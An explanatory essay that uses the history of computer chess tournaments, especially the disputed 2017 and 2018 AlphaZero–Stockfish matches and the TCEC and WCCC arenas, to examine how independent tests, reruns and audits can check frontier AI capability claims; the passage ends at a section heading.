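# Independent Tests of Frontier AI Capability Claims and the Practice of Chess Engine Tournaments

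## Chess engines, frontier models and the parts of a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system achieves a stated result on a stated task under stated conditions. Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance, publish such claims with nearly every release, often based on their own tests. Chess programmers once had the same problem. They could report how well their programs, called engines, played at home, but readers had no good way to compare one programmer's report with another's. Public contests gave them a common measure. Six programs competed in the first United States Computer Chess Championship in New York in August 1970, and similar contests have continued since. An anniversary notice from the sport's governing body, *2024 world computer chess championships* (2024), describes them as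 the longest-running experiment in computer science.

An arena is a standing contest or test, run by someone other than the entrants, in which all entrants meet the same published rules. Chess has several arenas, and their organisers have spent decades on questions that now come up whenever an AI company announces a score. These include how much computing power the system had, who picked the questions, and whether the system tested was the one on sale.

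### How an engine chooses a move

An engine takes a position and returns a move. Its two main parts are a search and an evaluation function. The search builds a tree of every available move, every reply, and every answer to each reply. The tree grows too fast to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and applies the evaluation function, which turns a position into a number.

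Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's engine AlphaZero, describe how this worked in the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source engine that volunteers develop. The evaluation was a weighted sum,

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

where each φ measures one feature of the position s, such as material, pawn structure or the safety of the king, and each w is a weight that the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Such a sum is only reliable in quiet positions, so the engine first plays out any pending captures and checks.

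The values then pass back up the tree by a rule called minimax. At its own turns the engine takes the move with the highest value, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the reply that is worst for itself. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves a great deal of this work. Suppose the engine has found a move worth +0.5 and, on examining another move, finds a reply that brings the value down to −1. It can drop that move at once. Whatever the remaining replies are worth, the opponent already has one that makes the move worse than +0.5. By Silver and colleagues' count Stockfish examined some 70 million positions a second in this fashion, while AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 and relied on a neural network to pick promising ones. (Stockfish has since replaced its weighted sum with a neural network too, and kept the alpha-beta search.)

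An engine searches deeper with more time or a faster machine, so its strength depends on its hardware and clock. Several aids also affect the result. A hash table stores positions the engine has already examined in memory, so that it need not repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. An opening book is a stored set of first moves that the engine's author or the organiser chooses; 14 of the 16 entrants in the 1977 world championship had one. An endgame tablebase is a database, computed backwards from checkmate, that gives the result with perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. An engine that ponders guesses the opponent's next move and works on its answer during the opponent's turn. If it guesses right a quarter of the time, it gains roughly as much as it would from 25% more thinking time.

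A good opening book or a large endgame tablebase can win a game for an engine whose search is no better than its opponent's. Organisers therefore have to decide which aids are part of what they want to measure.

### How developers test a frontier model

Testers usually measure a model's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the share of tasks solved. The model alone takes in text or images and produces an output. For anything longer than a single answer, testers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. On a programming task, the scaffold might let the model open files, run the code, read the error message and try again. The same model can get quite different scores with different scaffolds.

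Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, as opposed to the power used to train it. It corresponds to a chess engine's hardware and the time on its clock combined. A tester can increase it by letting the model reason longer, running many copies in parallel, or allowing more attempts.

The rule for counting attempts can change a headline figure by itself. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a given problem on each independent try, its expected score with one try is 30%. If the tester allows ten tries and counts the problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The score rises less on real benchmarks, because a model solves some problems every time and others never. Both figures would be true, but they describe different tests, and the ten-try figure is of practical use only to someone who can tell which of the ten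 answers is right.

Contamination and selective reporting can both make a score misleading. Contamination means that the model's training data included test questions or answers. It resembles an undeclared opening book, since the model may retrieve an answer that the tester wanted it to work out. Selective reporting means running several versions or trials and publishing only the best.

### The independent bodies

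The oldest international title was the World Computer Chess Championship (WCCC). Kaissa, a Soviet program, won the first in Stockholm in 1974, and the 28th and last took place in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), the volunteer body that organised the championship, ended it on the grounds that no human can beat the top programs any longer, most games between them end in draws, and further strength has little research value. ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* (2024) lists nine entrants for the final event. Stockfish was not among them, so even the world title was weak evidence of which engine was strongest at the time.

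Many followers of computer chess treat the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) as the true world championship, though TCEC disclaims the title. It has run since 2010 and says it also relies on voluntary work. Engines play around the clock, one game at a time, on machines that the organisers provide. Each season, engines advance through divisions, and the top two play a 100-game Superfinal.

Chess.com, a commercial playing site, relaunched its Computer Chess Championship in 2018 as a continuous series. Pete announced the first event for the company in *Live Now*. It began with 24 engines, narrowed the field to eight and then to two, and ended with a 200-game match. Earlier that year, Chess.com had joined forces with the team behind Komodo, a leading engine, so it had ties to one of the competitors.

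CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, publishes ratings of chess engines but does not name a champion. Chess Programming Wiki's *CCRL* describes it as the work of a group of enthusiasts, who run engine matches on their own computers and pool the games into ratings. Their machines differ in speed, so under CCRL's published conditions each tester first runs a benchmark program and adjusts the time control to match a reference processor. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, thanks six active testers and strongly advises readers to look at other groups' lists as well.

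### Turning a score into a rating gap

All of these bodies express strength in Elo ratings. In chess a win counts one point and a draw half a point, and the expected score is the average number of points per game. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A gap of 100 points gives about 64%, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. To go from a match result to a gap, one solves for d. With s as the share of points scored,

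d = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s))

In the Superfinal of TCEC's Season 29, in 2026, for example, Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against a newer engine, Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Draws count half, so Stockfish scored 59 points out of 100. The ratio 0.59/0.41 is about 1.44, its base-10 logarithm is 0.158, and multiplying by 400 gives a rating gap of 63 Elo points, with a margin of error that depends on the number of games.

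Only differences between ratings on the same list are meaningful. Adding 500 to every rating in a list would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so each list has to fix its own starting point. Banks gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled positions, and 3829 on the list for a related variant. The two scales aren't comparable, so the 264-point difference doesn't show that the engine is worse at the second game.

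Figures for progress over many years need similar care. The ICGA's anniversary notice puts the best programs at about 1600 in 1974 and 3600 today. If those ratings are taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the older program would score one point in every 100,000 games. Nobody has played that match, and a gap that large can only be estimated by chaining many comparisons between players of intermediate strength.

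The formula also applies only to scores against an opponent. Solving 59% of a benchmark does not give a model a 63-point rating lead, and the percentage depends on how difficult the questions are.

### The parts of a claim

A capability claim has six parts: the entrant, the task, the resources, the comparator, the result and the amount of human help. The Season 29 Superfinal provides all six, and readers can check an announcement about a frontier model against the same list.

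| Part | Season 29 Superfinal | What an announcement about a model would need to state |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant | Stockfish dev-20260318 on the organiser's hardware | Model version, settings, tools, scaffold and hardware |
| Task | 100 games of chess, in pairs with colours reversed | Benchmark, its version, the questions used and the scoring rule |
| Resources | 120 minutes a game plus 12 seconds a move | Time, inference compute and attempts per question |
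| Comparator | Reckless 0.10.0-dev-b5462f11 | The rival model, earlier model or human experts, and their conditions |
| Result | 41 wins, 36 draws, 23 losses | Score, number of questions and number of runs |
| Human help | None during play | Hints, choice of approach, and selection or repair of answers |

A capability claim can become meaningless if it leaves out one part, such as the opponent. An engine that scores 59% against Reckless has clearly beaten a strong rival, but the same score against an engine rated 400 points lower would be a poor result, since the rating formula predicts 91%.

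The entrant is the exact thing tested, and deciding what it includes takes some thought. The ICGA's rules for the 2007 WCCC defined an entry as a computing system together with one or more of the humans who programmed it. TCEC asks authors for a program and supplies the machine. A WCCC result therefore reflected the whole team, including its machine, while a TCEC result comes closer to showing which program is better on given hardware. Announcements about frontier models mostly resemble WCCC entries, because they present the combined performance of a model, a scaffold and a data centre, though readers tend to credit the model.

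A capability claim should list human help separately because people can contribute in ways the result doesn't show. At the WCCC, a person sat at the board and passed moves between the engine and the opponent. The rules of the 25th championship, reproduced on Chess Programming Wiki, limited this operator to a few actions, such as entering moves and answering the computer's requests. The monitor had to be placed so that the opponent could see everything. Someone who prompts a model over several weeks has far more opportunity to steer it, usually without an opponent watching.

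### From announcement to belief

Suppose a company announces that its model solved 80% of a set of hard physics problems, and a reader concludes that the model is good at physics. That inference needs three premises:

1. The result was obtained as described.
2. The result is representative of what the entrant does.
3. The test measures the ability named.

The parts of a capability claim can fail separately. If an engineer corrected some of the answers without disclosing it, the model did not obtain the result as described. If the company ran the test twenty times and published the best run, the announcement may be entirely accurate and still poorly predict the model's future performance. If the problems came from a textbook in the training data, even a typical and honestly reported score of 80% would measure recall rather than the claimed ability.

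Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find much the same gaps in what AI companies disclose. Public information, they write, rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. They are writing about safety and security claims, but their criticism readily applies to capability claims, where the same facts are missing and companies have at least as strong a motive to look good.

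A chess arena deals mainly with the first two premises. The organiser runs the games, so nobody has to take the conditions on trust, and 100 games under fixed rules leave an author little room to choose which ones count. The third premise is close to trivial if the claim is only that an engine can win chess games under those rules. It becomes difficult as soon as someone describes the winner as intelligent or good at planning. Experience from chess helps least with this difficulty, which arises from the start for frontier models because their developers usually name a broad ability, such as reasoning or research skill, and then test a narrow sample of it.

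### Three ways of checking

Some outputs can be verified without trusting or even knowing who produced them. A formal proof is the clearest example, because it is written in a language so strict that a program called a proof checker can confirm every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem in the headline. Even then, the proof does not show how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve, how much inference compute it used, or whether a mathematician supplied the main idea. Similarly, anyone can replay a chess game and confirm that it ends in checkmate, but the moves alone do not show what hardware was used to choose them or whether a grandmaster helped.

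A self-verifying output can permanently establish that a result exists. For a famous open problem, that may be most of what people want to know. But it is only one data point on whether the system can produce such results regularly, and the number of failed attempts is unknown.

Another way is to rerun the test, which in chess can be done on a home computer. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, a forum member, Kovaci, set out to replay the Season 29 Superfinal match-up this way, with several other engines added, to see how the result would carry over. Kovaci used the openings from the final but allowed only three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, on a single processor thread. The engines were public releases, whereas the final used development versions. After 46 rounds, Stockfish 18 led Reckless 0.9.0 by about 45 points, a smaller lead than Stockfish had in the final.

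The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a disagreement would have been hard to interpret because the versions, the thinking time and the field of opponents had all changed. If Reckless had come out ahead, the cause might have been luck in the final, greater strength in fast games or a weaker release of Stockfish. A rerun tests the original claim only to the extent that it keeps the parts of that claim fixed.

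Rerunning a test is harder with frontier models. An outsider may not have the scaffold or be able to pay for the inference compute, and the company may have changed the model since the announcement or never released it. Where a rerun is possible, it is a good test of whether a published score is typical, but it cannot show what happened inside the company during the first run.

To check how a developer ran a test, an auditor has to read the logs, count the unpublished runs, search the training data for the test questions, and ask who handled the answers. An audit can uncover facts that no proof checker or rerun can. It also depends on access that only the developer can give, so the terms of that access matter.

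None of these checks can by itself establish that a test measures the ability named in the claim. An audit can rule out contamination, and a rerun with fresh questions can show whether the score depends on the wording. Establishing what the test measures also requires an argument about what the ability consists of.

### Reputation and the released product

One argument against the need for independent tests is that customers will expose exaggerated claims. A large AI company makes announcements several times a year and wants people to believe the next one. If it exaggerates, customers will try the released model on their own work, find that it falls short and tell others. Their trials also have an advantage over any benchmark, because they test the ability the customers care about.

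Developers have reputations to protect, which deters them from fabricating claims, and a model that cannot do what its maker advertised will quickly disappoint many people. When a claim is far from the truth and users can judge the results of the task themselves, formal checking may add little more than a dated score.

The risk to a developer's reputation is a weaker deterrent when the distortion is subtle. A developer can report the best of several runs, or compare its new model at full power with a rival on default settings, without making a false statement, and customers have no way to notice. A reputation for accuracy is also evidence only if somebody checked the developer's earlier claims.

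Users can try the product, but they may get a version with less inference compute and a different scaffold from the one in the announcement, and they can't try anything the company keeps to itself. They also rarely tally their results. The top chess engines are so close that ranking them requires counting results over many games. On the CCRL's Fischer random list, Reckless 0.9.0 leads Stockfish 18 by eight points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 51%. Even after the more than 6,400 games that Banks reports for Reckless, its rating has a margin of eight points either way. A person who played both engines at home would lose to both and learn nothing about which is stronger. Users face a similar problem when a model's work is beyond what they can judge. Brundage and colleagues call assessments based on public information and publicly available products "valuable but insufficient",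 which seems right for the finer differences that companies like to advertise.

Chess organisers sometimes use what authors report about their own engines. Under TCEC's rules around 2018 and 2019, a new engine was given a temporary rating from the CCRL list. If CCRL had no rating for it, or too few games, the organisers used an approximate figure from the programmer's own tests. TCEC replaced the temporary rating with an official one after the engine had played an event.

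## How the AlphaZero claim was disputed and settled

On 5 December 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, announced that its self-taught program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Silver and colleagues reported the match in a preprint, which no journal had yet reviewed. DeepMind had chosen the settings and run both programs. Chess players and engine programmers quickly objected that the settings had weakened Stockfish, and the argument lasted a year. DeepMind then played a much longer match on terms closer to what the critics wanted, and volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero from its published description and entered their version in TCEC.

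### The match of December 2017

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, roughly how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the game's result. A search then follows one line of play after another. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network gave a high probability, or that have led to good positions. AlphaZero plays the move that the search has tried most often.

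DeepMind trained the network by having the program play 44 million games against itself, starting from random moves. After each adjustment, the network was meant to be better at predicting the results of the games and proposing the moves that the search had chosen. Training took only nine hours, but it used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks, and another 64 newer ones to update the network.

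AlphaZero used four TPUs for the match. Stockfish 8 had 64 processor threads and a one-gigabyte hash table. Each program had one minute per move, and neither could calculate during its opponent's turn. AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 with White, and won three and drew 47 with Black.

AlphaZero therefore scored 64 points out of 100, a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 Elo.

*Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, also converted the score to a rating gap and noted that the gap was fairly ordinary, though the score "looks like a shellacking." Stockfish had drawn nearly three-quarters of the games. The post added that DeepMind had released only ten of them, all AlphaZero wins.

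### How the settings could have weakened Stockfish

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Chess.com a statement, which Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad thought the match results were "not particularly meaningful" by themselves because of the time limit, the age of the Stockfish version, the size of the hash table and a thread count that nobody had properly tested.

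The fixed limit of one minute per move disabled Stockfish's time management. In a normal game, each player has a total amount of time to divide among its moves, and Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making the engine recognise critical positions and search them for longer. With a minute for every move, it spent as long on an obvious recapture as on a decisive move. Both programs had the same limit, but it could still disadvantage one more than the other. José Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and chess master, also found the choice odd, according to The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), because nearly all competitions for humans and engines allot time per game.

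The size of the hash table caused a longer technical argument. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish searched 4.2 billion positions in its minute, but its one-gigabyte table held only about 100 million. When the table is full, the engine overwrites old entries and may have to repeat the work. The effect can be worse on a machine with many threads, because Stockfish's threads share their results through the table. In *Alpha Zero*, a thread that BB+ started on the Open Chess forum, programmers gave widely different estimates of the loss in Elo. H.G. Muller, an engine author, thought that doubling an overfull table gained only 5 to 8 Elo, and that an engine needs room for about a tenth of the positions it counts. By his figures, Stockfish needed about 4 gigabytes, two doublings more than it had, so it lost between 10 and 16 Elo. Mark Lefler, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, pointed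 to tests on an older Stockfish that showed larger losses, and guessed 50 Elo. Both men said someone should measure the loss.

Stockfish 8 was also about a year old. Lefler estimated that the current development version was about 40 Elo stronger. Muller replied that DeepMind had made the natural choice, because version 8 was the latest official release and Stockfish had won TCEC in 2016. DeepMind described its opponent accurately on this point, but a reader who took "world champion" to mean the best engine available in December 2017 would have been misled.

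Another objection was that Stockfish had no opening book, so it had to work out its first moves during the game, whereas AlphaZero had practised openings in millions of training games. Muller disagreed that this training amounted to having a book. In his view, the network had learned chess in general and was finding good opening moves during play, as a conventional engine was free to do. In its favour, DeepMind had also run twelve 100-game matches, each starting from a popular human opening, and AlphaZero won every match. BB+ objected that AlphaZero had often played those same openings in training, and would have preferred an independent set.

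Lefler's guesses for the hash table and the old version add up to 90 Elo, almost all of AlphaZero's lead, before any allowance for the book or the clock. If he was right, the two programs were close to level, whereas Muller's view implied that most of the lead was real. Readers could not tell from the preprint which of them was right, because DeepMind had not varied the hash size or the version.

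Hardware was harder to put a number on, since the two programs ran on different kinds of chip. BB+ guessed that four TPUs could perform at least 100 times as many operations a second as Stockfish's processors, an advantage worth 200 Elo or more. Muller answered that a TPU is a single chip, with a power supply to match, and that Stockfish would run terribly on one. BB+ then agreed that electrical power was probably the most relevant comparison, and guessed that both machines drew around 300 watts. So the same two machines were either wildly mismatched or about equal, depending on the unit. (The next section takes up how arenas deal with this.)

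### What the critics conceded

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading grandmasters, made the harshest public criticism. Klein (2017) reported in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish needs an opening book to play at its best. AlphaZero had scored 75% with White, and Nakamura doubted that even God could do that against Stockfish unless Stockfish was handicapped. He thought AlphaZero would still have won a fair match, but by a smaller margin.

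Nakamura also told Doggers that AlphaZero had used Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his own laptop. Both claims were wrong. Stockfish had run on 64 threads, more than a laptop of the time had, and AlphaZero had played on four TPUs. He may have been thinking of the thousands of chips used in training. Romstad made the point better when he called DeepMind's "4 hours" of learning, the time AlphaZero had needed to overtake Stockfish, highly misleading given the hardware used.

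Larry Kaufman, the chess consultant for Komodo, called the achievement "rather incredible". He argued that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book, so a fairer opponent would have been a top engine with a good opening book. He also wanted to know how strong AlphaZero would be on an ordinary PC. He thought the dominance of engines like his own might be ending, but that it was too soon to say. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, and had no doubt that AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

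The disagreement was therefore narrower than the word "dishonest" suggests. Nobody quoted here disputed DeepMind's claim that a program knowing only the rules could reach the level of the best engines by playing against itself. Even a loss of 100 Elo would have left AlphaZero roughly equal to Stockfish. The settings mattered for DeepMind's other claim, that AlphaZero "convincingly defeated" the champion. Muller thought it irrelevant whether the lead was 90 points or 100. BB+ replied that anyone who advertises a crushing win should be strict about the conditions, especially the opponent's.

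### The match of 2018

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. DeepMind had played a new 1,000-game match under conditions modelled on TCEC's. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that the games took place early in 2018, and that Stockfish now had endgame tablebases and 32 times as much hash table memory.

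| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | No | Yes |
| Time for each side | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's machine | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's result | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
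| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

The new score comes from 155 wins and 839 half points, or 574.5 out of 1,000, and 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255) is about 52. AlphaZero had won again, with Stockfish managing its own time and using a large hash table, and its lead had roughly halved. Accounts of the match are not all reliable on this. Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, an article for the chess publisher ChessBase, gives the new lead as 104 Elo and the old hash table as 32 megabytes. Neither figure agrees with the published papers. (He is not the David Silver who led the research.)

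DeepMind also ran extra matches to address the remaining complaints. One was against the newest development version of Stockfish as of 13 January 2018, shortly before the release of Stockfish 9. AlphaZero did about as well as it had against version 8, so the 40 Elo gain that Lefler expected from a newer version hardly showed. Matthew Lai, one of the paper's authors, explained in a personal capacity on the TalkChess forum that a new version usually gains less against a different kind of opponent than against its predecessor (*Alphazero news*, on a thread page that opens with a post by duncan, 2018).

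For the opening-book match, DeepMind gave Stockfish a book computed with Stockfish itself. AlphaZero had no book and chose some of its early moves at random so that the games would not repeat. It won this match too. The paper showed the results only as coloured bars, which a forum member measured to estimate the percentages. By those estimates, Stockfish's wins with White rose from 1% without the book to 9% with it, but AlphaZero's wins with Black rose from 4% to 18%, so Stockfish's score with White fell from 48.5% to 45.5%. Stockfish's score with Black rose by about the same amount, leaving its overall score almost unchanged.

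Lai guessed that the book always gave the same move in the same position and may have kept steering Stockfish into a poor line. If so, the match tested that particular book more than opening books in general. Laskos (2018), in *Alphazero news*, had tested a more varied book at home, with Stockfish using it against an AlphaZero-like engine. The book lowered that engine's rating by at least 50 Elo, though in fast games. Lai agreed that a book helps a lot when time is short, but was unsure that it made much difference at three hours a game. Nakamura and Kaufman's complaint was examined fairly but not fully resolved.

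The match from TCEC's opening positions was larger. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes the paper's supplement, which says DeepMind played 100 games from each of 50 openings, or 5,000 in all. AlphaZero won, but probably by a smaller margin than from the normal starting position. Readers again disagreed about the exact score. In the discussion with matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, one put it at 54.5% and another at about 57%, or leads of 31 and 49 Elo. Lai attributed the smaller margin to openings that favour one side so heavily that either program would tend to win from that side.

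Nobody tested the hardware complaint directly, because no machine runs both programs well. Silver and colleagues wrote that each program had used the hardware it was designed for, and compared one TPU to a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy. Albert Silver noted that a $1,200 card performed almost as well. AlphaZero's machine was therefore expensive for a home user, but not a supercomputer.

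The matches in which DeepMind reduced AlphaZero's thinking time but not Stockfish's were more informative. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reported that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. A machine ten times slower would need ten times as long for the same search, so these matches also show, roughly, that AlphaZero would still have beaten Stockfish on hardware a tenth as fast. A hardware advantage of up to a factor of ten therefore cannot explain AlphaZero's win, but the factor of 100 that BB+ had suggested still could, if one accepts operations per second as the right unit.

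McGourty wrote that the evidence of AlphaZero's superiority "seems conclusive", but listed two remaining doubts, about the hardware and the recently released Stockfish 10. His judgement looks right for the claim DeepMind made, which was about a particular version of Stockfish, because AlphaZero won every match played at full time, whatever the opening or the version of Stockfish.

### Why the lead shrank

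The bad settings of 2017 may have been worth 48 Elo to AlphaZero, the difference between 100 and 52. Some of the evidence supports this. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%.

But AlphaZero had changed as well. Pete describes the 2018 program as an updated version, and DeepMind's accompanying blog post, *AlphaZero*, presents the new evaluation as one that "confirms and updates" the preliminary results. The better conditions therefore helped Stockfish by more than 48 points if the new version was stronger, and by less if it was weaker. DeepMind did not publish a match between the two versions, or one between the new AlphaZero and Stockfish under the old settings. Either would have helped to separate the effect of the new version from that of the better conditions.

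Both programs also had more time. Three hours plus 15 seconds a move averages two and a half minutes a move over an 80-move game. Stockfish had fewer processor threads than before. A 100-game score has a margin of error of some 30 Elo either way, so part of the fall could be luck. The halving of the lead is good evidence that the 2017 figure overstated what AlphaZero would score under tournament conditions. It doesn't show how much any one setting contributed, and the dispute between Muller and Lefler over the hash table remains as unresolved as it was in 2017.

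All of these results also came from DeepMind. A journal's reviewers can ask for better conditions and clearer reporting, but they do not normally replay the games. DeepMind published 210 games this time, a small share of the thousands it had played. Daniel Shawul, an engine programmer, told Lai on the forum that many people would not be satisfied with in-house testing under "supposedly fair conditions", and asked for the code and the trained networks. Lai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems to release without a lot of work, and that the algorithm mattered more than DeepMind's implementation. He said DeepMind had published the algorithm in enough detail for others to build their own.

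### Leela Chess Zero

By then others were already doing so. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that reproduces AlphaZero's method, and anyone could download and test it. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes it as a distributed effort adapted from a similar project for Go. In the TalkChess thread *Alphazero news* (main line, 2018), where users were examining DeepMind's new games, Laskos reported that Leela on his own computer beat Stockfish 8 heavily, much as AlphaZero had in the *Science* paper, and lost slightly to Stockfish 10.

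A home test has the same weakness as a developer's test, because one person picks the settings. TCEC offered a better test. In Season 14, which ended in early 2019, Leela finished ahead of the established engines Komodo and Houdini to reach the Superfinal against Stockfish. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish continues to dominate computer chess, wins TCEC S14*, few people expected a close match. Stockfish won by 50.5 to 49.5, with ten wins, nine losses and 81 draws.

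TCEC's rule for stopping games early may have decided the Season 14 title. In game 65, Leela reached a position that was a certain win with perfect play, but it failed to find the win and drew. In earlier seasons, TCEC had ended a game and awarded the win once both engines had evaluated one side as ahead by 6.5 for several moves. The organisers raised the threshold to 10 for Season 14, and Leela's evaluation reached only 8.92. According to Chessdom, Leela would have won the game under the old rule. The match would then have finished 50–50 if every other game had stayed the same.

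Leela and Stockfish met again in the final of Season 15, which ran from March to May 2019. This time Leela won by 53.5 to 46.5, with 14 wins, seven losses and 79 draws. Its 24-point Elo lead was small enough that it could have been luck over 100 games. Leela scored 103 points out of 200 across the two finals, so the engines seem about equal. That was still a remarkable result for the method, because this Stockfish was newer than Stockfish 8. Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 15* lists it as development version 19050918, a number that suggests a date of May 2019.

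These finals confirmed the part of DeepMind's claim that mattered most to researchers, that a program can learn chess by playing itself and compete with the best conventional engine. The people who showed this had no connection to DeepMind, and neither team controlled the tournament. Stockfish won the title back in Season 16 and beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in Season 28, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. These later results don't affect whether DeepMind's claim was true when DeepMind made it.

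Leela's results are much weaker evidence about AlphaZero itself. In *The TCEC15 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler, a grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's games for a book, recognised the same readiness to give up material for active pieces in Leela's Season 15 final, and the same kinds of blocked position that Stockfish misjudged. But Leela had its own trained networks and developers, who had brought in an experimental network that drew on DeepMind's latest findings for the Season 14 final. Leela could have been weaker or stronger than AlphaZero, so its 2019 score cannot show whether AlphaZero really won 155 games and lost six the year before.

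Muller had hoped that someone could persuade DeepMind to play at the WCCC, but DeepMind never entered AlphaZero there or in TCEC. By the time the *Science* paper appeared, the company had moved on to a newer version that it said was stronger. DeepMind made the only measurements of AlphaZero's strength.

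## Equal hardware and equal thinking time

The two machines in the AlphaZero match looked about equal in power consumption but very unequal in operations per second. Chess organisers have to choose between such measures before every event because they want resource parity, which means that all entrants have the same resources by some stated measure.

An organiser can run every engine on identical machines, or allow different machines that cost the same or draw the same power. The organiser can also give every entrant equal time on the kind of machine that suits it, or set no limit and let each team bring whatever it can get. The same engines may finish in a different order under each arrangement. Identical machines favour the program that makes the best use of that particular machine. When there are no limits, the advantage goes to the team that can field the strongest system, which is easier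 with more money.

*The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* recounts that Ken Thompson published a short paper in 1982 showing a strong correlation between speed and playing strength. The WCCC had no hardware limit, and Thompson's paper accelerated a race for faster computers that culminated in Deep Blue, which had roughly 500 purpose-built chips.

### The eight-core limit

From 2002 the ICGA ran a single world championship, open to any machine. In late 2008 its president, David Levy, announced in *Times They Are A Changing* that no entry in the 2009 championship could use more than eight cores. A core is a unit of a processor that can run a program by itself. Shops sold eight-core machines, but some teams had begun to bring dozens of cores, and Levy did not want to tell most programmers that they had to do the same. "One should not be able to buy the title in this way," he wrote. Bigger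 machines could play in a separate open tournament, without the world title.

Levy did not apply the limit to Go and several other games because programs had not yet reached the level of the human champions in those games, and the ICGA wanted them to get there as fast as possible. Chess programs had already reached that level, so the aim in chess was now mainly to discover which program was best. The right hardware rule therefore depended on the purpose of the contest, which seems correct whether or not eight cores was the right limit.

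Levy had never liked the alternative of handicapping programs by the power of their hardware, because he thought nobody could do it fairly. He recalled that in 1981 his team's program, running on a small home computer, finished well ahead of one running on a mainframe.

Many programmers objected to the limit. Brian Richardson, who wrote the engine Tinker, posted a letter to Levy in the discussion with Williamson in *Leveling The Playing Feild*. He argued that using even a few processors effectively takes an enormous amount of work, and that programmers who do that work deserve a reward as much as those who prepare opening books. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, thought rich teams would still have an advantage under the limit, because they could run a large cluster around the clock before the event to prepare their opening books, then compete on eight cores.

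Lukas Cimiotti and Hyatt disagreed about how much strength the extra cores added. Cimiotti had built a cluster of five eight-core computers that could run Rybka, the leading engine of the time, and he guessed that it was 80 to 90 Elo stronger than his fastest single computer. Hyatt thought this impossible. From the output Rybka displayed during a game, he inferred that each computer was searching its own share of the available moves. Most of the computers would then be working on moves that nobody would play, and in his experience five computers used this way search at most one and a half times as fast as one. He estimated that gaining 100 Elo required searching about four times as fast.

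Some programmers also sided with Levy. During the 2009 championship, H.G. Muller reported the participants' arguments that large clusters would scare off amateurs and that programmers would spend their time on cluster code that ordinary users could not run. Muller proposed a compromise, a cluster of four computers with four cores each, but it got little support.

A more practical flaw was that the rule limited the number of cores but not their quality. *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC (updated)* (Levy, 2009) specified eight logical cores on a single motherboard. The winner and three of its closest rivals brought eight-core machines with the same fast Intel processor, while The Baron had four cores at 2.0 GHz. Spock pointed out in *Maybe you should try single-core next year* that the event had therefore kept both the expensive hardware and the large differences that the limit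 was meant to remove. Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, complained that the rule banned clusters of ordinary parts and encouraged expensive workstations.

The hardware limit caused a year of argument but did not change the winner. ChessBase's *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* (2009) lists Rybka first in both the limited event, where it ran on eight cores, and the open one, where it ran on 52. The ICGA later disqualified Rybka over copied code.

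### Two titles

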